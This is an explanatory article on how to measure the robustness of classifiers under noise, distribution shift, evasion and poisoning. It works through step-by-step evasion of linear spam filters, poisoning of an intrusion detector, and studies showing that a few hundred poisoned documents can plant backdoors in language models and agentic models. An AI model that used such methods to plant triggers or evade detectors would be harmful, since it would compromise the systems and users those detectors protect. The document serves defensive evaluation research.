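Some researchers think that both extremes are poor guides. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argued that a noise test overlooks small but real regions of error, while a worst-case test can give full weight to a region so tiny that nothing would land in it by chance. They proposed a scale between the two. It uses the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. For a chosen number q, the evaluator raises the loss under each random change to the power q, takes the average, and then takes the q-th root:

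(average of loss^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the maximum counts. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 equally likely changes give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 10. The result is 0.11 for q = 1, about 0.33 for q = 2, about 5 for q = 10 and about 9.3 for q = 100.

The measure is hard to estimate when q is large, because random sampling rarely finds the few changes that cause a high loss. Rice and colleagues start with random changes and then gradually steer the sampling towards changes with a high loss. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with q = 1,000, plain random sampling gave an estimate of 1.2 and their method gave 5.0. The higher estimate is better, because missing the damaging changes makes the estimate too low. But a direct attack found an average loss of 18.1, so even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case.

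| Average loss on CIFAR-10 | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Training on attacked images | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network has the lower loss at q = 1 and the higher one from q = 10 onwards. The scale shows where the ranking changes, which the two extremes alone would not, but q has no everyday meaning. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and propose a measure that is easier to interpret. An input counts as robust if the classifier is right under at least a given share of random changes, such as 99 per cent, which leaves a tolerance of 1 per cent. The evaluator reports the share of inputs that pass.

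Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training, including the loss of clean accuracy. In a simple model with two bell-curve classes, they prove that for any tolerance above zero, this loss vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, but it remains when the tolerance is zero.

The linear case helps explain why the relaxed requirement is so easy to meet. Suppose the random changes are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r in 3,072 dimensions. A linear classifier is right under at least 99 per cent of them if its boundary is at least 0.042r from the input, so passing the test guarantees protection only against attacks of up to about 4 per cent of r. Allowing only one error in a million raises this to only about 9 per cent.

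Robey and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with their method was robust to 99 per cent of random changes on 88.55 per cent of test images, compared with 82.90 per cent for the best of the attack-trained models. Under attack, their model classified 0.71 per cent of images correctly, compared with 50.02 per cent for that attack-trained model. Allowing failures on 1 per cent of random changes may be reasonable for a camera with a noisy sensor, but a spammer would look for the changes that cause those failures.

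Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found a flaw in the definition. An input passes if the classifier is right under most random changes to it, even if the classifier is wrong about the unchanged input. They constructed a classifier that misclassifies one of two data points and still gets a perfect score, because the region of error is a thin spike ending at that point. The measure was introduced partly to produce classifiers between those of ordinary training and those of worst-case training, but this flaw means that the best classifiers under it need not lie between the two. The paper's remedy is to fail an input if the classifier misclassifies either the original or too many of its randomly changed versions.

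The ranking of training methods can depend on whether evaluators include images that the classifier gets wrong before any change. Zhang and colleagues exclude these images and object that Robey and colleagues' code includes them. By Zhang and colleagues' count, training on attacked images makes 98.01 per cent of the correctly classified images robust to 99 per cent of random changes, compared with 92.56 per cent for the kind of training Robey and colleagues propose. Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy gives about 82.2 and 83.2 per cent of all test images, which reverses the order.

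Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train for noise, since training against attacks already gives high robustness to it. Recent theory also links the two kinds of training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) derives a training method from a lower bound on robustness to random changes. The method is ordinary training on attacked inputs, except that it gives less weight to the most damaging ones.

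### Corruptions and natural shifts

Shifted data can differ from the original test set in far more ways than noisy data can. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of artificial shifts for images. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and digital compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severities each, which makes 75 test conditions. Developers are not allowed to train on any of them.

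Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), gives the formulas. For each kind of corruption, the corruption error is the classifier's error summed over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much the corruption raises each network's error. Averaging either figure over the 15 corruptions gives an overall score.

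The two scores can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose the reference network has a clean error of 40 per cent and errors of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent at the five severities. A newer network has a clean error of 20 per cent and errors of 32, 44, 56, 68 and 80 per cent. Its corruption error is 280/350, or 0.8, so it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. Its relative corruption error is 180/150, or 1.2, so corruption raises its error more than it raises the reference network's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness changed negligibly from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet networks. Most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better performance on clean ones.

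The corruptions are the same for every classifier, so a plot of error against severity is not a robustness curve, though it looks like one. An evaluator could get a little closer to an attack by recording, for each image, whether any of the 15 corruptions at a given severity causes an error, but this would simulate an attacker who can choose from only 15 changes to the image.

The severity labels can also mislead. Ford and colleagues tested a network on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C and measured 57 per cent accuracy when they added the noise themselves. Accuracy was only 10 per cent on the published files with nominally the same noise, because saving the images as JPEGs had altered them slightly. Later benchmarks are designed to have more realistic corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes one, ImageNet-3DCC,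 that uses the three-dimensional geometry of the scene to produce effects such as fog and motion blur.

Natural shifts, such as photographs other people collected later, raise the same problem of separating robustness from general accuracy. Rohan Taori and colleagues addressed it in 2020 with a measure called effective robustness. They plotted many ordinary models' accuracy on the original test set against their accuracy on the shifted one and fitted a curve. A new model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy the curve predicts from its original score. For example, if ordinary models with 75 per cent accuracy on the original test set typically get 63 per cent on the shifted one, a model that gets 75 and 68 has an effective robustness of 5 points.

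Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial corruptions often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most techniques they examined gave no effective robustness. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. If gains on artificial blur do not reliably carry over to new photographs, there is even less reason to expect them to carry over to attacks. Effective robustness also depends on the models used to fit the curve, and it describes only the shifts tested.

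### The smallest harmful shift

Other measures quantify how far the data must shift before performance falls below an acceptable level. Hongseok Namkoong, Yuanzhe Ma and Peter Glynn proposed such a measure of stability in 2022. It resembles the minimal adversarial distance, but it describes the whole data distribution instead of a single input. They quantify the shift using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

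Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of its test data and its owner can tolerate up to 20 per cent. The smallest shift that reaches this limit makes the inputs that the classifier gets wrong four times as common and the others slightly rarer. Its size is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.95) ≈ 0.14.

This calculation uses only the classifier's error rate. If performance is measured by plain accuracy and every reweighting of the data is allowed, two classifiers with the same clean error get the same stability score, even if one collapses under a weak attack and the other does not.

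The measure is more informative when the evaluator restricts the shift, as Suyash Gupta and Dominik Rothenhäusler did in 2021. For example, suppose only the mix of languages in a company's mail can change. A spam filter is wrong on 2 per cent of English messages and 26 per cent of the rest, and 90 per cent of the mail is English, so its overall error is 4.4 per cent. If the owner will accept an overall error of up to 14 per cent, the filter reaches that limit when the share of other languages rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The owner can judge whether that rise is likely and watch for it.

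Shifts of this kind only change how common the existing types of message are, so they never produce a new word such as "pi11s". An evaluator could also allow each input to move by up to s and look for the worst resulting distribution, but this is the same calculation as an attack of strength s. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes finding a principled way to analyse robustness to shift as an open problem.

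### Whether robustness to attack and to shift go together

Even if one test cannot replace the other, training against attacks might also help with shifted data, depending on the shift. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an attack-trained one on a version of the corruption benchmark. The figures are accuracies averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on attacked images |
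|---|---|---|
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |

The average hides large losses. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, the attack-trained network was right on 55.3 per cent of images and the ordinary one on 85.7 per cent. Someone who relied on either the average or the robustness curve to pick a network for a camera that must work in fog would choose badly.

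There is some evidence of a benefit outside image recognition. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) studies networks that learn from focal recordings, in which the microphone points at a particular bird, and then identify birds in passive recordings of a whole landscape. Training against attacks improved performance under this shift, which arises naturally from how people collect the sounds.

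*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) offers a partial theoretical explanation for the mixed results. It considers data with a spurious correlation, in which a feature usually accompanies the right answer in training but has no real connection with it. For example, a spam filter might be trained on mail in which 95 per cent of the adverts come from one sender, then be used on mail in which adverts come from many. Adversarial perturbations can make a model better or worse at coping with such a shift, depending on how strong the spurious correlation is and how easily each feature separates the classes.

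## Choosing the attacker, the unit of strength and the performance measure

Unlike a noise test, a robustness curve requires a description of the attacker, because the most damaging attack depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the 2014 procedure of Biggio and colleagues, the evaluator first describes an attacker, then works out that attacker's best attack, applies it to the data and measures performance. The evaluator then repeats the attack at greater strength. The evaluator's choices affect the height and shape of the curve, and some of them change which classifier looks more robust.

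### Describing the attacker

The attacker's goal determines which errors the evaluator should count. A spammer who wants adverts delivered commits what Biggio and colleagues call an integrity violation, and the share of spam that the filter misses measures the spammer's success. A rival who wants a shop's order confirmations to land in the spam folder commits an availability violation, which denies legitimate users a service, so the evaluator has to count blocked legitimate mail. In a privacy violation, the attacker uses the classifier to extract confidential information. Any of these attacks may target a few inputs or as many as possible.

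The evaluator describes what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier's parameters (such as the points for each word), and what feedback the attacker can get by submitting inputs. Biggio and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that they can keep very little of this secret.

Capability covers what the attacker can change. An attacker may control training data, test data or both, and may be able to make attacks more or less common. The evaluator also states how many inputs of each class the attacker controls, which features the attacker can alter, and by how much. The attack must still do its job afterwards, so a spammer cannot delete the name of the product. Biggio and colleagues worked through three cases:

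| | Spam filter | Login by face and fingerprint | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | get as much spam delivered as possible | log in as one particular user | get as many intrusions past the detector as possible |
| Knowledge | the words, their points and the threshold | the user's identity and which traits the system checks | the features and the kind of classifier |
| Capability | change up to a set number of words in every spam message | fake one trait perfectly | add harmless-looking traffic to the training data |
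| Unit of strength | words changed | one trait faked, or none | share of the training data |

An evasion test changes the malicious test inputs and leaves the training data and the legitimate test inputs as they were. For the spam filter, Biggio and colleagues also trained on earlier emails and tested on later ones, as the owner of a real filter has to do. As a check, the left end of the curve should match the clean performance measured in the usual way.

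### Attacking a linear filter word by word

For a linear spam filter that records only whether each word is present, the best attack takes three steps:

1. Sort the words on the filter's list by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
2. Take the heaviest word. If it counts towards spam and the message contains it, misspell it. If it counts towards legitimate mail and the message lacks it, insert it. Otherwise leave it alone.
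3. Move on to the next heaviest word, and continue until the allowance runs out or the list ends.

Each change lowers the score by the size of that word's weight, regardless of the other changes. Starting with the changes that lower the score most therefore gives the lowest possible score for any number of changes. Most other classifiers lack this property, so the evaluator has to search for damaging changes.

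Suppose two spam filters score a message that contains five words that count towards spam. Both filters add a constant (the bias) of −3.5 and, as before, a score above zero means spam. One filter gives the five words weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other gives each word a weight of 1.8. Both sets of weights add up to 9, so both filters start with a score of 5.5.

| Words misspelled | Score with weights 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Score with five weights of 1.8 |
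|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −1.7 |

The message gets past the uneven filter after two changes and past the even one after four. In this example, dividing the score by the heaviest weight predicts both counts. It gives 1.1 and 3.06, which round up to 2 and 4 because the spammer can't change a fraction of a word. In general, the division gives only a lower limit on the number of changes, because the spammer can use each heavy word just once.

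Biggio and colleagues applied these changes to the list of words in each email instead of rewriting the email itself. This is fast, but it doesn't show whether anyone would still buy from an advert with fifty altered words. An evaluator who does the same should rewrite at least a few of the emails in full and read them.

### Even weights as a measure of robustness

The filter with even weights follows Kolcz and Teo's advice in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009). They reasoned that a spammer can guess many of the most heavily weighted words. One of their methods is to train several filters, each on a random selection of the words, and average their weights. Some of those filters are trained without the most informative words and have to rely on others. Globerson and Roweis had already warned in 2006 against giving too much weight to any single feature, and had trained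 classifiers against an opponent who deletes features.

Kolcz and Teo measured evenness with F(k), the share of the total weight (ignoring signs) that the k heaviest words hold. In 2010, Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned this into a single number for a filter with n words:

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))].

E is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 0 if a single word holds all the weight. For the weights 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the values of F are 5/9, 6/9, 7/9, 8/9 and 1, so E is about 0.56.

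E takes little computation because it doesn't require running an attack, but it can rank filters wrongly. Suppose the filter with five weights of 1.8 also has a word such as "seminar" with a weight of −6. Its E is 0.72, so it still looks more even than the filter with E of 0.56. But the spammer can lower the message's score from 5.5 to −0.5 by adding that one word. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes a more direct measure called hardness of evasion. It is based on the smallest change that gets each malicious input past the classifier, much like the minimal adversarial distance.

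In the 2010 experiments, evenness and robustness usually rose together. The experiments combined linear filters in two ways, using either Kolcz and Teo's random selection of words or bagging, which trains each filter on a random sample of the messages. Bagging made the weights more even and improved robustness for both learning algorithms. Selecting words at random made one algorithm's weights slightly more even in some settings, but never made that algorithm's filters more robust when the spammer knew the weights. An evaluator can use E to pick promising filters, but still has to attack them to measure their robustness.

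### A performance measure for spam

The ROC curve plots the share of spam caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the whole curve is a common summary, but most of that area comes from thresholds no mail provider would use. Biggio and colleagues therefore count only the part with false positive rates up to 10 per cent and call it AUC₁₀%. Its maximum is 0.1, so multiplying it by ten gives the average share of spam caught over that range. For example, a value of 0.08 means an average of 80 per cent.

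The area under the whole curve can rank two spam filters in the wrong order for a mail provider. If one filter catches 60 per cent of spam at false positive rates up to 10 per cent and all of it above that, and a second catches 95 per cent at every rate, the areas are 0.96 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Their values of AUC₁₀% are 0.06 and 0.095, which puts the second filter ahead.

The measure suits spam filtering because losing a legitimate message usually harms the user much more than having to delete an advert. It also suits the word-flipping attack, which lowers the score of every spam message as far as it can. The attack therefore does the most damage it can at every threshold, and the evaluator can draw the whole ROC curve from one attacked test set. But 10 per cent is a generous limit. An owner who will lose at most one legitimate message in a thousand uses only the first hundredth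 of the range that AUC₁₀% averages over, and should also check the share of spam caught at that rate.

### Filters that look alike until someone attacks them

In the 2014 experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Each filter used either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine (SVM), with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. All eight performed about equally well on unchanged mail, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, reaching zero at 30 to 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every attack strength.

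The 2010 experiments varied the attacker's knowledge instead. An attacker with full knowledge changed words in exactly the order of their weights. To simulate partial knowledge, the researchers swapped 10,000 randomly chosen pairs in the sorted list of 20,000 words. To simulate an attacker with no idea which words mattered most, they shuffled the whole list. For logistic regression, they reported how many changes it took to lower AUC₁₀% to 0.08:

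| What the attacker knows about the order of the weights | Changes needed |
|---|---|
| Everything | fewer than 20 |
| Part of it | more than 60 |
| Nothing | more than 400 |

Even the least informed of these attackers knows which words count towards spam and which count against it, so an attacker without that knowledge might need even more changes. A plot of performance after 50 changes is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the attacker knew.

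The attacker's knowledge can also change how classifiers rank. The same researchers tested SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up points from several hundred tests, such as whether an email's header is malformed. Its developers had adjusted the points by hand and spread them much more evenly than a learning algorithm would. The hand-set points did worse than learned ones on unchanged mail. They were much more robust against an attacker who knew the full order of the tests by points, similarly robust against one who knew part of it, and less robust against one who knew none of it. A likely reason is that a few heavily weighted tests are a weakness only if the attacker knows which ones to target.

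The unit of strength is also imprecise in the SpamAssassin experiment, where each change reverses the result of one test and some tests may be much harder to fool than others. The work of reversing twenty tests is not comparable to the work of misspelling twenty words.

### Faking a face or a fingerprint

Biggio and colleagues tested the common belief that an impostor must fake both traits to fool a system that checks a face and a fingerprint. They used a standard set of matching scores from 517 people. Making fake fingers is slow, so they simulated perfect copies by replacing the impostor's score for one trait with the real user's score. They compared error rates at the threshold where the system accepts 90 per cent of genuine attempts.

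| Attack | Share of impostors accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Perfect copy of the face | 10% |
| Perfect copy of the fingerprint | about 70% |

One fake trait was often enough because a very good fingerprint match can outweigh a poor face match. For each trait, the system calculates how much more likely the score is for a genuine user than for an impostor, then multiplies the two ratios.

The share of genuine users accepted stays at 90 per cent throughout, so a plot of that measure alone would show no effect from the attack. The unit of strength is very coarse, because the attacker fakes a trait perfectly or not at all. Biggio and colleagues accept that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. An evaluator who could make fakes of varying quality, or record what each one cost, could plot a curve instead of two points.

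### A few large changes or many small ones

For a numerical input such as an image, the attacker can spread a change over many features or concentrate it on a few. Suppose two linear classifiers both give an image a score of 10. One relies on a single pixel with a weight of 5, and the other on 25 pixels with a weight of 2 each. The distance formulas for linear classifiers give:

| How the evaluator measures the change | One weight of 5 | 25 weights of 2 |
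|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all pixels | 2 | 5 |
| Euclidean length | 2 | 1 |
| Largest change to any one pixel | 2 | 0.2 |

The unit of strength alone determines which of the two classifiers looks more robust. The one with 25 equal weights looks two and a half times as robust as the other if strength is the sum of the changes, but only half as robust if strength is Euclidean length.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used earlier results in optimisation to explain when weights of similar size help. Under mild conditions, training an SVM against the worst bounded changes to its data gives the same classifier as training it normally with a penalty on the weights. The right penalty depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. If the limit is on the sum of their sizes, the trainer should penalise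 the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size. If the limit is on their Euclidean length, the ordinary SVM already has the right penalty. Kolcz and Teo's advice is therefore right for a spammer who wants to change few words, but not for every attacker.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam and malicious PDF files, limiting how many features the attacker could change and plotting AUC₁₀%. The SVM with a penalty on its largest weight did best, and they write that its performance "degrades more gracefully under attack". They also attacked an image of a handwritten 9 to make the classifier read it as an 8. The SVM with the penalty on its largest weight did better when the attacker changed a few pixels, but the ordinary SVM did better when the attacker changed many pixels slightly. They showed this result on only one image, so the theory supports it more strongly than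 the experiment does.

The PDF test also exposed a weakness in the measure of evenness. Demontis and colleagues found that one classifier had less even weights than the ordinary SVM but was still harder to evade. Their measure counts all the weights, including those that matter only if the attacker can remove keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a malicious PDF but can't safely remove them, because the file might stop working. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) derives the penalty on the largest weight differently, by limiting how far the score can move when features change. On Android malware, the resulting classifier was more secure than ones that used earlier rules of thumb for evening out the weights.

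A sensible unit of strength measures what the attacker has to use up or wants to keep low. For a spammer, that might be the number of words altered; for someone who doctors photographs, the visible difference from the original; and for someone trying to get around a language model's safeguards, the number of attempts or hours it takes.

### Poisoning an intrusion detector

In a poisoning test, the horizontal axis shows how much of the training data the attacker controls. Biggio and colleagues tested a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Such detectors retrain on recent traffic, so an attacker can influence what they learn. The detector represents each packet only by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. An attacker can therefore shuffle the bytes of a packet from a planned intrusion to get a harmless packet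 with exactly the same counts. Because the shuffled packet does no harm, nobody has a reason to remove it from the training data.

The parameter γ controls how closely the detector fits individual training packets. Without poisoning, the detector performed slightly better with γ set to 0.5 than to 0.01, but with about 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, it already performed worse. At 0.01, performance stayed almost level until the poisoned share passed 30 per cent and then declined very slowly. At 0.5, the detector had learned to accept a small region around every training packet, including the poisoned ones, which probably explains both its better performance on clean data and its weakness under poisoning.

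The training set began with 20,000 legitimate packets, so 1 per cent is about 200 poisoned packets. The attacker copied these from the 205 malicious packets in the test set, so at 1 per cent there was roughly one copy for each malicious test packet. If one nearby copy is enough to make the closely fitting detector accept an intrusion, 200 packets might also work against a much larger training set, where they would be far less than 1 per cent. The experiment could not test this because it varied the amount of poison but not the amount of clean data.

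### The breakdown point

Statisticians studied bad data long before spam filters came under attack. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives the definition of the breakdown point that David Donoho and Peter Huber published in 1983. If arbitrary values are added to a sample of good observations, the breakdown point is the smallest share of the combined sample that they must make up to be able to move the estimate without bound.

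The five measurements 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and median of 12. If an attacker adds one enormous number, one value in six is bad. That is enough to make the mean as large as the attacker wants, but the median moves only to 12.5. With four enormous numbers added, the median is 14, still one of the good values. With five, half the sample is bad and the median can also be as large as the attacker wants.

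Many standard methods are as fragile as the mean. *Robust subset selection* (2020) proves this for best subset selection, a way of choosing which variables to use in a regression, and proposes a version that tolerates a chosen number of bad observations. At the other extreme, an estimator that always returns 7 never breaks down, just as a constant classifier never loses accuracy. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) describes the usual solution, which is to compare only estimators whose output shifts and rescales with the data. Among these, the highest possible breakdown point is one half, and the median reaches it.

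A classifier's accuracy is bounded, so applying the breakdown point to it requires a threshold for failure. An evaluator could, for example, report the smallest share of poisoned data at which accuracy falls below 80 per cent. This shows where the classifier fails but gives little information about how its accuracy declines before then. In the example above, the median moves from 12 to 14 before it breaks down, and its breakdown point of one half does not reflect that change. Using the breakdown point also assumes that the share of bad data is the right unit of attack strength, which recent work on large models calls into question.

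### Counting poisoned examples or measuring their share

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small white patch in the corner of an image. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor performance measure. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several common classifiers on images of handwritten digits and clothes. With 5 per cent of the digit data poisoned, the clean accuracy of logistic regression rose by 0.05 percentage points, while the trigger worked 98.6 per cent of the time. Across all the backdoor tests, the trigger worked at least 96.7 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 points. Plotted against the share of data poisoned, clean accuracy would be nearly level, while accuracy on images with the trigger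 would already be very low at the smallest share tested.

Researchers used to describe the strength of poisoning attacks by the share of training data the attacker controls. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is the right unit for language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish, which they measured by how unpredictable its output became.

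The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The larger models trained on much more clean text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model therefore looks about 22 times as fragile as the smallest if attack strength is measured by the poisoned share of the text, but about equally robust if it is measured by the number of poisoned documents.

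For an attacker who has to get each document onto the web, the number of documents is a closer measure of the effort required than their share of the training text. An attack that needs only 250 documents gets easier as companies collect more text, because there are more places to plant them. Earlier work assumed instead that attackers control 0.1 per cent of the training text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That assumption makes large models look safe, because it implies an attacker would have to plant more documents than anyone could.

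Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, even with a hundred times as much clean data. *SilentCall* (2026), which covers backdoors in models that call software tools, also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The number needed depends on the attack, so 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. They left open whether backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that some do.

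*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation using a very simple model, a single artificial neuron. If the neuron cannot learn new features and the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times as strong to work as well as before. If the neuron can learn new features, it learns from the poisoned data to detect the trigger, which then only has to be 10 times as strong. The share still matters in this model, but much less than older theory would suggest.

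### When more clean data helps the attacker

Neither the number of poisoned training examples nor their share of the training set is always a reliable measure of an attack's strength. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled only 9.8 per cent of them as 7. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set. This lowered the share of poisoned images without changing their number, but the classifier now labelled 60.5 per cent of the patched images as 7.

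This is probably because the classifier could at first fit the false labels without using the patch, by learning to label every digit from 0 to 4 as 7. The clean images ruled that out, leaving the patch as the only way to fit the false labels. The contrast between poisoned and clean data matters here, and neither the count nor the share of poisoned images measures it.

A robustness curve uses the worst attack up to each strength, so an evaluator should test smaller amounts of poison as well as the maximum, and carry the worst result forward. Clarke and colleagues trained language models on 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned, with the aim of making the models answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The attack worked 58.7 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned, but never when none or all of them were. A plot of these results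 would show robustness recovering as the attack gets stronger, even though an attacker who could poison everything could choose to poison only 30 per cent.

The poisoned share of the training data remains a reasonable unit when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew gradually, with no sudden threshold, and roughly followed a power law, C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with model size and training length, so a curve from a small model cannot be applied directly to a large one.

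The better unit depends on the attack, so a report on poisoning should give the number of poisoned examples, the size of the training set and the kind of clean data it contains. Readers can then redraw the curve in either unit and check whether the ranking changes.

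## Measuring the curve with attacks that adapt to the classifier

For a linear spam filter, an evaluator can calculate the attacker's best move exactly. For most neural networks, the evaluator can't do this and has to search for damaging changes, which may miss some. If an attack fools the classifier with a change of size 2, the minimal adversarial distance is at most 2, but a better attack might need only 0.5. If the attack finds nothing, either the classifier is robust or the attack is poor.

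A curve measured with attacks therefore lies on or above the true robustness curve. *RobustBench* (2020) states that, for image classifiers, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while proofs give a lower bound that is often much too low. A gentle slope can mean that the classifier degrades gracefully, or only that the attack is weak.

### How an attack can miss

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. The evaluator chooses a loss, a number that should grow as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The gradient measures how a small change to each feature, such as a pixel, would affect the loss. The attack takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the total change exceeds the allowed strength, the attack reduces it to the limit. It then computes a new gradient and steps again. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD). A one-step attack moves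 the full allowed distance along the first gradient and stops.

The gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current input. A one-step attack relies on the same direction staying useful all the way to the limit. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, but it can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss, even though a damaging change exists elsewhere.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* contains an example of a weak attack. It measured the Robustness Index (accuracy averaged over attack strengths up to a maximum) of two classifiers that detect phishing web addresses. Both combine many decision trees, but a random forest averages the trees' answers, while XGBoost adds up many small corrections.

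| Attack | Index for random forest | Index for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 0.977 | 0.981 |
| ZOO | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.805 | 0.653 |
| Square Attack | 0.793 | 0.362 |

ZOO estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and recording how the loss changes. XGBoost's score is constant within small regions of the input space, so most of these changes have no effect and ZOO finds no direction to follow. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. An evaluator who ran only ZOO would draw an almost level curve for XGBoost and rank it above the random forest, but the random forest ranks higher under Square Attack.

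### One strength at a time, or one distance per input

PGD is a fixed-strength attack. It searches for the most damaging change of size at most s, and it either succeeds or fails on each input at that strength. To draw a curve, the evaluator has to run it at many strengths. If the attack succeeds on an input at strength 0.5, it also counts as succeeding at 1.0, even if the run at 1.0 fails.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest damaging change to each input, so a single run gives all the distances needed to draw the whole curve.

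Attacks can search for the smallest change in several ways. One well-known attack maximises the loss minus a penalty on the size of the change, then adjusts the penalty until the change is as small as possible. Scionis and colleagues adapted PGD so that the limit on the size of the change shrinks after each success and grows after each failure.

The evaluator should keep attack strength separate from search effort. Strength describes what the attacker may change, while effort is the computation used to find the change. A limit on strength can reflect a real constraint, such as the need to keep an advert readable, but a limit on effort rarely does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

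### Defences that failed against attacks made for them

Many early defences for image classifiers looked robust because their designers tested them with existing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that some defences merely disrupt the gradient, so attacks that follow it fail even though damaging changes to the image still exist. The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and got past seven.

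The 2019 guidelines therefore ask evaluators to design attacks for each defence. Carlini and colleagues call this the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers developed and tuned those attacks on earlier defences. The guidelines let the owner keep only a small secret from the attacker, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by submitting inputs.

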